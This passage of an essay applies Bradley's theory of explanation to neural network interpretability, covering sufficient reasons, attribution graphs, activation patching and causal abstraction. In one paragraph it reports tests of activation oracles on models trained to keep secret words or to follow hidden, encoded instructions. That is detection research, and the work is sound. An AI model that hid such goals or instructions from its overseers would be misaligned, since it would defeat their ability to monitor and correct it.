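for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every position i in S, then κ(x) = c,

and such that removing any position from S would make this false. It is "minimal" only in that sense, and another set with fewer positions may also do the job. The condition is a link as Bradley understands the term. Its antecedent omits input values that the outcome didn't need, while the full input remains available as the base.

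A sufficient reason can still be very narrow, because each value it keeps has to match exactly. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) point out that giving a patient's height as between 1.75 and 1.84 metres is more insightful than giving it as 1.825. Their "inflated" explanations replace each exact value with a set of values that is as large as possible without changing the class. They call the resulting rule a stronger and more informative statement, which is also Bradley's assessment.

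The paper's example is a program that grades students. It adds 0.3 times the quiz mark, 0.6 times the exam mark and 0.1 times the homework mark, and uses the mark for an optional project instead if that is higher. A result of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B. The quiz and project marks are a sufficient reason for that grade, because the project alone guarantees 8 and, with 5 on the quiz, even full marks on the exam and homework give only 8.5. The inflated rule is that anyone with a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 gets a B. The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and just under 9, but the method widens each range in small steps and stops at the last step where it can confirm that the grade won't change.

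### Counting the cases

An even smaller classifier makes it possible to count every case. Let f take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃.

For the input 1101, f outputs 1. At least three links lead from this input to the output:

| Antecedent of the link | Inputs covered | Functions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1 | 1 of 16 | 32,768 |
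| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 4 of 16 | 4,096 |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1, or x₃ = 1 | 10 of 16 | 64 |

The antecedents become less detailed from top to bottom, so by the proof above, each link entails those higher in the table. The only sufficient reason for this output is "x₁ = x₂ = 1". Inflating it changes nothing, because an inflated explanation has to widen each value independently of the others, and f could output 0 if either value changed while x₃ was 0. The condition in the bottom row needs an "or" that spans several inputs. It covers every case in which f outputs 1, so no true link from the inputs to this output can be stronger.

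The last column shows how strong each link is for someone who doesn't know f. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of sixteen inputs. A link that covers n inputs fixes n of the outputs and leaves 2¹⁶⁻ⁿ possible functions. To someone who considered all the functions equally likely, the first link would have a probability of 1 in 2 and the last a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the most informative of the three links would also be the most likely to be false.

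None of these links specifies what would have produced a 0, although the last one happens to cover every 1. Izza and colleagues also define contrastive explanations, which answer "why not some other class?" A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can alter the class when only those inputs change. For 1101 there are two, x₁ alone and x₂ alone. Each sufficient reason is a minimal set that contains at least one member of every contrastive explanation, so the sufficient reason here must include both x₁ and x₂.

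### What coverage adds to entailment

Entailment doesn't rank every pair of links. For the input 1111, "x₁ = x₂ = 1" and "x₃ = 1" are each sufficient reasons. Neither condition entails the other, since 1100 meets only the first and 0010 meets only the second, so neither link is stronger by Bradley's definition. He could recommend combining them with "or", which gives the bottom row of the table, but this doesn't help anyone who has to choose between the two.

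Coverage, the share of possible cases that satisfy the antecedent, does rank them. "x₃ = 1" covers 8 of the 16 inputs and "x₁ = x₂ = 1" covers 4. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) defines an explanation's coverage as the set of inputs it explains. The paper uses coverage to discard redundant explanations, which can become very numerous when a method ignores constraints between inputs. For example, if x₂ could be 1 only when x₁ was also 1, then "x₂ = 1" and "x₁ = x₂ = 1" would cover the same possible inputs, so mentioning x₁ would add nothing.

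If one link covers every case that another covers and more, it has at least as much coverage however we weight the cases. When neither link covers all of the other's cases, which one has more coverage depends on the weights. In the example above, "x₃ = 1" covers half of all possible inputs, but if x₃ were almost always 0 in practice, it would cover hardly any actual ones. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) measures coverage on both real datasets and artificial data, because a real dataset may contain too few cases to show how general a rule is. Choosing weights is harder for language models, since most possible strings of tokens are gibberish that nobody would type.

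A link's strength and coverage matter only if the base satisfies its antecedent. "If x₃ = 1, the output is 1" covers twice as many inputs as the sufficient reason for 1101, but it can't explain the output for 1101, because x₃ is 0 there.

### What provable explanations achieve

Widening the range for one value can leave less room to widen another, so the order matters. Rocha Filho and colleagues compare two ways to handle this. Onestep calculates directly how far each limit can move and moves it all the way. Twostep restricts some early expansions to leave more room for later ones. They tested both on 12 datasets, with linear classifiers and simple neural networks. Twostep's rules covered up to 72.6 percent more cases but took about 56 percent longer to compute.

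In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) allow an explanation to be any formula about the inputs that guarantees the class, rather than requiring a separate range for each input value. The ten-input condition in the example above would qualify. Their program combines a description of the exact input with the assumption that the network assigns some other class. These contradict each other, and the program uses the proof of the contradiction to extract a formula that is true of the exact input and still excludes every other class, a method called Craig interpolation. The formula can cover combinations of values, such as a region of high heart attack risk that depends on both greater age and lower blood pressure. Formulas that cover more are logically weaker, as Labbaf and colleagues say, but a weaker formula in the antecedent makes the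 link stronger.

They tried several versions of the method on three networks. One version gave these averages per explanation:

| What the network classifies | Input values | Hidden neurons | Time | Inequalities in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 s | 51 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 0.30 s | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10.4 s | 209 |

On the heart attack network, sufficient reasons freed 38 percent of the input values from their original settings, and interval explanations, which allow a range for each value, freed 79 percent. Space explanations freed all of them in less time than either. But when Labbaf and colleagues compared the regions directly, the space and interval explanations usually overlapped without either containing the other. Entailment therefore couldn't be used to rank the two methods' results, even though the space explanations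 had relaxed more values.

The space explanations were also much longer, at 51 inequalities compared with about 9 for the intervals. Deleting unnecessary inequalities shortens a formula, and also strengthens the link if the shorter formula covers more cases. In one version of the method, this reduced the heart attack formulas from 51 inequalities to about 4, but the average time rose from 0.04 seconds to almost 17 seconds. On the other two networks, the same process ran out of time. The version designed to produce the weakest formulas needed an average of more than 67,000 inequalities for a handwritten digit, so the formula with the strongest link a program can find may be too long for anyone to read.

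Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes longer, because the usual method starts with the whole image and tries to release one pixel at a time. After each attempt, a verification program must check that no permitted change to the released pixels could alter the class. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, do most of this checking on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike in such a way that any set of pixels that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. A set that fails on the smaller network may still suffice for the original, so in doubtful cases the program splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

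This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from about 31 to 20 minutes for small colour photographs, and from six and a half hours to just under three for traffic signs. Anchors, a popular method that tests a rule on samples instead of proving it, took about a second at most, but Bassan and colleagues found that its explanations were sufficient for only 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the photographs. A rule that holds in a sample of cases can easily have exceptions that the sample missed, which should worry anyone who infers a general link from a few experiments on a language model.

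Even the proven explanations are limited in scope. The released pixels can vary only within a fixed distance of their original values, so the link holds only for images close to the original, not for every image with the selected pixels. The networks are also tiny compared with language models, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

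### Links for the Dallas prompt

We therefore can't give a proof for the Dallas prompt, but we can still compare the links behind the three explanations of "Austin". The link in the explanation by exact activations has no exceptions, but it covers hardly anything beyond the prompt itself.

One can strengthen the link without leaving the level of activations. The output probabilities depend only on the last vector at the final position, so the antecedent needs to mention only that vector. It can then expand to include every vector that makes "Austin" the most probable output. The resulting link covers every prompt that the model completes with "Austin", so no true link to this output covers more. But it nearly restates what it is meant to explain, so it tells the reader little about why the model answered "Austin".

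Bradley's standard allows the reply that an explanation can contain several links, which together are stronger than any one of them if the others add something new. The feature diagram suggests a chain of links, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "Austin". The link about the final vector doesn't include the step from "Dallas" to "Texas". Neither explanation entails the other, and combining them would give a stronger explanation than either.

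The entailment proof applies directly to the last step of the chain. The full list of activations determines which features are active, so if the link from features to "Austin" is true, it is stronger than the link from the full list. For the diagram to give a true link, the antecedent has to specify how active the features must be and what else has to hold.

The rule that the model names the capital of whichever state it represents is more general still. It replaces particular features with the phrase "represents Texas", which may also cover other patterns of activation, provided that a bridge principle connects the phrase to them. The rule also covers forty-nine other states. It does this by adding links to Albany, Sacramento and the rest, rather than by removing detail from a link to "Austin", and by Bradley's standard all these links together are stronger than one. The added links also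 help to explain the original output, because they show that the model's answer depended on which state it represented. The general link about coughs, by contrast, showed that the conductor's annoyance didn't depend on who coughed.

Bradley would prefer a combination to any of the three explanations as it stands. By his criteria, the best explanation would take its base from the list of activations and its link from the rule, with a statement connecting the two. If the rule is false, the strongest true link would be somewhat narrower, perhaps one about features.

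The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" leaves open whether that narrower link needs "Dallas" in its antecedent. If the "Texas" and "say a capital" features are enough to produce "Austin" without the shortcut, "Dallas" can be removed, which makes the link stronger. The swap that produced "Sacramento" suggests that the shortcut is fairly weak, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A more direct test would put the "Texas" features into the Oakland prompt, which doesn't mention Dallas, and check whether the model answers "Austin".

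## The base: the particular input and its activations

Bradley would keep Dallas in the base because it was in the prompt, even if the "Texas" and "say a capital" features turn out to be enough for "Austin" and the link no longer needs to mention Dallas. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* he argues that a base should contain as much information as possible, even the physics of the fundamental particles, though he concedes that this may seem strange.

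### Why more detail might always be better

Bradley imagines a curious ancient Greek who wants to know why Socrates died. Someone tells her he drank poison. She asks which poison and learns it was hemlock. She then asks how hemlock kills. Nobody at the time could have told her, but a modern biologist could explain that it contains coniine, which disrupts the central nervous system, and a chemist could add that coniine paralyses muscles by blocking the receptors that make them contract. Her next question would be for a physicist. All her questions are reasonable, and each answer seems to improve the explanation.

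Real people stop asking much sooner. To account for this, Bradley borrows Peter Railton's idea of an "ideal explanatory text", which contains everything that could be relevant to explaining an event. Nobody could write or read such a text, but an ordinary explanation works by conveying part of it. Railton didn't specify how much the text contains. Bradley thinks it should contain every true sentence, so adding any truth to an explanation brings it closer to the ideal and makes it objectively better. How useful the explanation is to particular listeners is a separate matter, which depends on what they want to know and how much they can take in.

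Suppose someone adds that Socrates held the cup in his left hand. Bradley insists that this makes the explanation better as well as more informative, though it hardly seems better. He imagines a person who believes in Dexter, a god who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. She knows that Socrates was right-handed, and can't understand why he died until she learns which hand he used. Any fact could be explanatory in this way to someone with suitable background beliefs, so a base with more facts would satisfy more possible listeners.

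### Objections to the maximal base

The story of the curious Greek supports a weaker conclusion than Bradley's. She asks for more detail about the particular case only in her first question. In the others she asks how hemlock works, and the answers give her new links, such as "coniine blocks these receptors", along with the matching facts about Socrates. She also asks only about things that contributed to his death, and the choice of hand did not contribute to it.

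The Dexter example has a different weakness. Dexter doesn't exist, so the hand had nothing to do with why Socrates died. Mentioning it is useful to someone whose false belief it corrects, but Bradley himself separates usefulness from merit. Counting all possible listeners makes his standard independent of any one of them, but also makes it hard to rank the hemlock above the hand. Each would satisfy some possible listener, and there is no obvious way to count how many.

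If the ideal text contains every true sentence, then Socrates's death and the conductor's annoyance have the same ideal text, so closeness to that text can't make something a better explanation of one than of the other. The text also contains "Socrates died", and a base that included this would entail the explanandum without any link. Bradley therefore has to keep the explanandum out of the base, but once he excludes one truth because it doesn't explain anything, he will find it harder to insist on keeping the left hand.

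He mentions but doesn't adopt a weaker position, in which informativeness is one explanatory virtue among several and another might favour removing information. The right amount of detail would then be a compromise between these virtues.

Pafla and colleagues describe a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients who score at least 2 get a same-day cardiology review. One patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing and raised troponin scores 2.5. When a doctor asks why the patient qualified, the nurse cites the tracing and the troponin.

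The nurse's base leaves out the patient's age and the fact that the patient had no clear cause outside the heart. Such a cause would have lowered the score to 1.5 and reversed the decision. Age adds half a point to every older patient's score but never changes a decision, because all the other terms are whole numbers and an extra half point can't lift a score from below 2 to 2 or above. By Bradley's standard both omissions make her explanation worse, but the decision depended only on the missing cause. If the doctor had asked why the score was 2.5, her explanation would have needed the age as well.

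How much detail matters therefore depends on what is being explained. A change in one activation that is too small to affect the answer "Austin" would probably still alter its probability slightly. Explaining why the probability had its exact value therefore requires far more of the activations than explaining why the answer was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

### Three bases for one output

The base for a model's output could be the input, the activations at one layer, or all the activations together with the weights. Bradley doesn't discuss neural networks, but we can apply his standard by asking what each of these entails about the others.

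| Base | What it entails by itself | What it entails if we also know the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Nothing about the activations or the output | Every activation and the output probabilities |
| The activations at one layer, at every position | Neither the input nor the output | All later activations and the output probabilities, but the input only if no other input gives the same activations |
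| All activations and the weights | The input, the output, and what the model would do with any other input | The same |

The last row assumes that no two tokens have the same embedding, so that the text can be recovered from the first vectors. The activations at a single position entail much less than the second row suggests, because later attention layers also use the vectors at other positions.

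The input and the weights together entail every activation, and the activations and the weights together entail the input. By Bradley's definition these two bases are equally strong, although one contains a huge list of numbers that the other lacks. A preference for informative bases is therefore no reason to add the activations once we have the input and the weights. The activations are informative to people only because people can't do the arithmetic, and Bradley wanted to set such human limits aside. Given the weights, the short sentence about Dallas is also at least as strong as the activations at any single layer, so the base with the most information need not be the one that looks most technical.

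Second, a base that includes the weights already entails every true link from the network's inputs to its outputs, so stating the link adds nothing. It makes more sense to count the weights as part of the link, or as background knowledge, to keep the two parts of an explanation separate. The weights are the same for every prompt, much as a law is the same for every case.

### Activations that no input produces

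The choice of base also affects how much the link claims. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one internal activation h = x₁ + x₂. Its output is

y = max(h, 0) − 2 · max(h − 2, 0).

The inputs can make h equal 0, 1 or 2, and the output y is then 0, 1 or 2 as well. So for every input, if h is at least 1, the output is positive. But this doesn't hold for every possible value of h. If a researcher sets h to 5, the output is 5 − 6 = −1.

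In general, a link that holds for every possible activation also holds for every input, because each input produces some activation. The reverse doesn't follow. A link over all activations therefore claims more and, if true, is better by Bradley's standard.

Interventions often test this stronger claim. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the "British Columbia" features into the Dallas prompt at eight times their usual strength, they probably created activations that no text would produce. The experiment worked, which supports a link that extends some way beyond real inputs. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the link might still have held for every prompt anyone could type, just as the rule about h holds for every input despite the result at h = 5. Someone who plans to alter the model's activations needs the stronger link, but it isn't necessary for predicting the model's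 answers.

### One molecule and one neuron

A description can be low-level without being detailed. Bradley discusses a sealed glass container of water that someone heats until the glass cracks. One explanation is that a particular molecule hit the glass with more than a certain momentum. Another is that the water was boiling. The second seems better, which looks like evidence that removing information can improve a base.

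Bradley replies that the boiling explanation isn't less informative than the claim about molecule A. Neither statement entails the other, and A could have been moving unusually fast by chance in water that wasn't boiling. "The water was boiling" also implies that the other molecules were moving fast, which the claim about A leaves out. A proper test would compare "the water was boiling" with the positions and momenta of enough molecules to guarantee that it was boiling, and Bradley thinks this longer description explains the crack at least as well.

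An explanation that names one neuron is like the claim about molecule A. It may give the neuron's activation exactly, but it leaves out the other neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, have the same problem. If a neuron responds to both Texas and cattle, we can't tell from its activation which of them mattered on this run. We might be able to tell from the rest of the activations, just as the other molecules determine whether the water is boiling.

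An explanation that names a larger component instead may be true even if most of that component contributed nothing. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that searches for circuits among individual neurons as well as larger parts. It found that many neurons were irrelevant even though they belonged to components that coarser methods had identified as important.

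Like a neuron, a single feature can be too narrow a unit, though features are supposed to be better. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew.

A group label such as "say 'during'" could mean that at least one feature in the group is active, in which case naming an active feature entails the label and is more informative. The label could also mean that the features together promote "during" strongly enough to produce it. One feature's activity doesn't entail this, and leaving out the others loses information, just as mentioning only molecule A does.

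### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes many features, so it gives a much fuller base than one neuron does. It still leaves out a good deal, and Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the omissions.

The transcoder reproduces the model's MLP outputs only approximately. The largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. A transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 percent, with an average of 88 features active per token. When the researchers replaced that smaller model's MLP layers with the transcoder and didn't correct the errors, the most probable next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

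In a graph, the correction for these errors appears as separate error nodes. Nobody can interpret them, and no arrows lead into them, so a path traced back to one stops there. In an extreme case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

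Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the features account for. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that a reader can trace from the prompt to the output. An example graph made with a transcoder of 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

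Researchers then prune the graph, because the full version can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are smaller still. They often leave out features that the authors consider necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a maths problem", and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output the remaining features could account for. Bradley would call the pruned graph a worse explanation that is more useful. That description fits well here, because the researchers prune mainly to make the graph readable.

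The omission of attention is more serious, because it can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally", because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show this reason. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it shows which information moved between positions but not why. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

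Graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because features for familiar people and things suppress its "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone with only the Jordan graph would have had to pick them out from tens of millions of inactive features.

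### Contrast and Garfinkel's rabbit

The comparison with Batkin worked because it changed the question from "why did the model answer?" to "why did it answer in this case but not in the other?" Many philosophers think all explanations involve such a contrast.

Bradley uses an example from Alan Garfinkel to show that such a contrast leaves room for full detail. Garfinkel asked in 1981 why a rabbit was eaten. A high-level answer is that there were a lot of foxes. A low-level answer is that the rabbit passed through the "capture space" of a particular fox, roughly the area where that fox could catch it. Garfinkel objected that the low-level answer explains only why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit. With so many foxes around, another would probably have caught it if this one hadn't.

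Bradley thinks Garfinkel made two mistakes. The first was to mention one fox and discard the information about the others, as in the case of molecule A. The second was to compare what happened with a situation in which a different fox catches the rabbit, so that the outcome is the same. A better low-level explanation would give the exact locations of the rabbit and 200 foxes, and contrast this with a situation in which there are only nine foxes, at locations where none would catch the same rabbit. This explanation is as detailed as anyone could want, and it explains why the rabbit was eaten rather than not eaten.

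A defender of Garfinkel could reply that the contrast works mainly because of the difference between 200 and nine foxes, which is a fact about the population. That seems right, and it suggests the high-level fact belongs somewhere in the explanation. But it doesn't show that the locations should be left out, because the base can include them and still entail that there were 200 foxes.

The two sides of a contrast also have to exclude each other. "Bob coughed rather than Alice" isn't a proper contrast, because both of them could have coughed. Bradley therefore writes "Bob coughed and Alice didn't, rather than Alice coughed and Bob didn't". Lindsey and colleagues followed the same rule in their swaps on the Dallas prompt. The "Texas" and "California" features could be active at the same time, so the researchers had to suppress one group as well as activate the other.

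### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and replace some of its activations with values recorded on another. The second prompt determines which contrast they test. Patching in activations from the Oakland prompt tests why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Activations from a prompt about Houston would probably leave the answer unchanged, because Houston is also in Texas. A researcher who tried only Houston might conclude that the patched activations didn't matter.

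Patching is one form of ablation, in which researchers overwrite an activation to remove its influence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe several choices of replacement value:

- **Zero.** This removes everything the activation carried, but zero is an arbitrary value, and the model may rarely or never encounter it.
- **Noise.** Researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the prompt and use the activations that result. Like zero, this can take the model well outside its normal range.
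- **Another prompt's value.** This removes only what differs between the two prompts.
- **An average over many prompts.** This removes what varies among them and keeps what they have in common.

Their main case was a circuit in GPT-2 that Kevin Wang and colleagues had described in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To test whether the circuit accounts for this, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name survives:

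100 × (F(correct) − F(incorrect)) / (M(correct) − M(incorrect)).

Here M is the score the full model gives a name before converting scores into probabilities, and F is the score it gives after the ablation. A result of 100 percent means the circuit alone scores "Mary" above "John" by the same margin as the full model.

Wang and colleagues had reported 87 percent. They ablated whole components and replaced their values with averages over sentences that contained three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time:

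| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections between components rather than whole components | Much higher |
| Use values from individual prompts rather than averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, ignoring where the circuit is supposed to act | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

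Some combinations scored above 100 percent, and others scored below zero, meaning the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with separate connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Every sentence in the set should be completed with a name, so replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while setting them to zero removes it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros to researchers who want the circuit to include what makes the model output a name, and averages to those who want only what determines which name. They conclude that the circuit for a task can't be defined without specifying the ablation.

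Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about position that the program needs but that is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection therefore breaks the program, while replacing its value with one from another input has no effect. Earlier researchers had used zeroing to decide which circuit was correct and replacement to search for it, so their search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used replacement for both, and adapted the methods to work on connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

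Other differences are harder to excuse this way. The score depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages, which is irrelevant to the question of how GPT-2 chooses a name. Scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that performs well on average may therefore be a poor explanation of any single output.

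Later methods still depend on such choices. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried each intervention at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect.

Attribution graphs also have a built-in contrast, since they compare each feature's activity with zero. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has strength a(s) · w(s→t). With attention frozen, this is exactly how much the direct input to *t* would fall if *s* were at zero. Zero is a sensible alternative because most features are inactive on any given token. But arrows from an inactive feature always have strength zero, so a graph can't show that the "can't answer" features mattered by being inactive.

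### Putting activations into words

Some recent methods give a base in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The roughly one million training examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

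To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. This gives every inserted activation the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its size. The description therefore starts from a base that has already lost some information.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where the models followed hidden instructions that they had to decode from the prompt, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method scored 52 percent. These results used activations from the entire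 prompt, though using a single position worked better for the secret word.

They also gave oracles the difference between a model's activations on a prompt before and after retraining. This puts the contrast directly into the base, so the question becomes what the retraining changed. The oracles identified the subject of the retraining, such as risky financial advice, about as well as existing methods.

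These results are impressive as a way to find hypotheses, since the secret word never appeared in the text, but they are much weaker as statements of a base. A base has to be true, so answers that are wrong four times out of five need independent support. A wrong or missing answer also doesn't show that the information was absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes retrained oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Users also can't rely on an oracle's own estimate of its confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's written confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct, and finds the same problem in oracles.

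*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach that needs no correct answers for training. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation similar to the original. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

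In Bradley's terms, this method rewards strength. If the second model could rebuild the activation perfectly, the text would contain as much information as the activation, at least for that model. But the text might carry that information in a private code, so a sentence could help with reconstruction even though it is false when read as English. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions include demonstrably false claims about the input, and that further training doesn't make these less frequent.

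*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether training makes the descriptions more plausible. Plausibility rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent for autoencoders that began with implausible descriptions, and fell from 21 to 7.6 percent for those that began with more plausible ones. The researchers caution that their results might not carry over to larger models. They also decline to call an implausible description false, because a model reading a baking recipe could be computing something about dogs, as its description says, though this is unlikely.

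When a verbal description of the activations makes a claim about the prompt, a reader can check it against the prompt. No such text is available for checking a claim that the model was thinking of a secret word or had recognised a test, and these are the cases where a description in words would be most valuable. The error rate on claims about the prompt gives some idea of how far to trust the others, but the two kinds of claim might not be wrong equally often. For the Dallas prompt, "the model represented Texas" is easier to believe than a sentence from an autoencoder would be on its own, because researchers changed the activations behind that claim and the model's answer changed too.

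## Connecting activations to higher-level terms

We can't tell from a list of activations alone that the model represented Texas. Suppose an explanation has such a list as its base, and its link is that the model names the capital of whichever state it represents. To conclude that the model names Austin, we need a further premise that these activations represent Texas, because the base contains only numbers and the link is about states.

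### From scarlet to red

The same gap opens with Sophie the pigeon if the base mentions scarlet and the link mentions red, since logic alone doesn't connect the two words. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley fills it with the premise "scarlet is a determinate of red", which means that scarlet is one specific way of being red. He calls this a grounding principle, and a more general name is bridge principle. One could pack it into the link, but he finds it clearer to keep the two apart. An explanation of "Austin" could take the same form:

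| Part | Pigeon | Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The card is scarlet | The activations had these exact values |
| Bridge principle | Scarlet is a determinate of red | Activations in a certain range represent Texas |
| Link | If the card is red, the pigeon pecks | If the model represents a state and has to give its capital, it gives the right one |

Bradley accepts that if explanations were better without bridges, the best explanation of anything would come from the lowest-level science. Bases should probably use lower-level terms, because these are more informative, and links would then have to use lower-level terms too. He doesn't claim that explanations are in fact better without bridges.

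He considers three reasons for preferring higher-level links anyway: they avoid long lists joined by "or", they bring out what different cases have in common, and they suit our interests. He finds none of them very strong. He suspects that if the cases on the list are very different, using a single word for them creates only the illusion that they have something in common.

That suspicion applies more strongly to "represents Texas" than to "red". Anyone who knows the words "scarlet" and "red" knows that scarlet is a kind of red, but researchers can be wrong about whether a pattern of activations represents Texas, because that is a factual question about one network.

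### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when one causal description of a system is a correct simplification of another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a foundation for interpretability. They treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, each consisting of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. The network is the low-level model L, whose variables are activations, and the explanation is the high-level model H, whose variables might be "the state the model represents" and "the answer".

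Two maps connect the models. The map τ turns a complete set of low-level values into a set of high-level values, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is a correct simplification of L under these maps if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(run(L after *i*)) = run(H after ω(*i*)).

To find the effect of an intervention, we can intervene on the network L, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first, apply it to the high-level model H and run that. The condition requires both methods to give the same answer. Every state of H must have a counterpart in L, but the maps can leave many strange patterns of activation in L untranslated.

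To build τ, researchers usually give each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a rule that maps the group's values to high-level ones. This simplifies the network by merging variables, merging values and dropping any low-level variables left over. Geiger and colleagues relate the merging of values to Yablo's pigeon, where the choice is whether to distinguish crimson from scarlet.

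The sorting rule is a bridge principle in mathematical form. A correlation between the pattern in L and the state in H isn't enough to make the rule correct. If the pattern had no effect on the output, changing the state in H would change the output but changing the pattern in L would not, so the condition would fail.

### Swapping one variable

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. With objects written as 0 or 1, the inputs 1100 and 1001 get "yes" and 1101 gets "no". An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁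 and B₂ are equal.

A small hand-built network can do this too. Its first layer has four neurons:

max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0), max(x₃ − x₄, 0) and max(x₄ − x₃, 0).

Let p be the sum of the first two and q the sum of the last two, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a pair that doesn't match. The rest of the network computes

y = max(|p − q| − 0.99 · (p + q), 0),

which is 0 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no". The proposed bridge is that the first two neurons stand for B₁ and the last two for B₂, and that equal activations within a group mean "match".

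An interchange intervention tests this by giving part of the network the values it has on a different input, known as the source:

1. Run the network on the original input, 0010. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so y = 0.01, which is "no".
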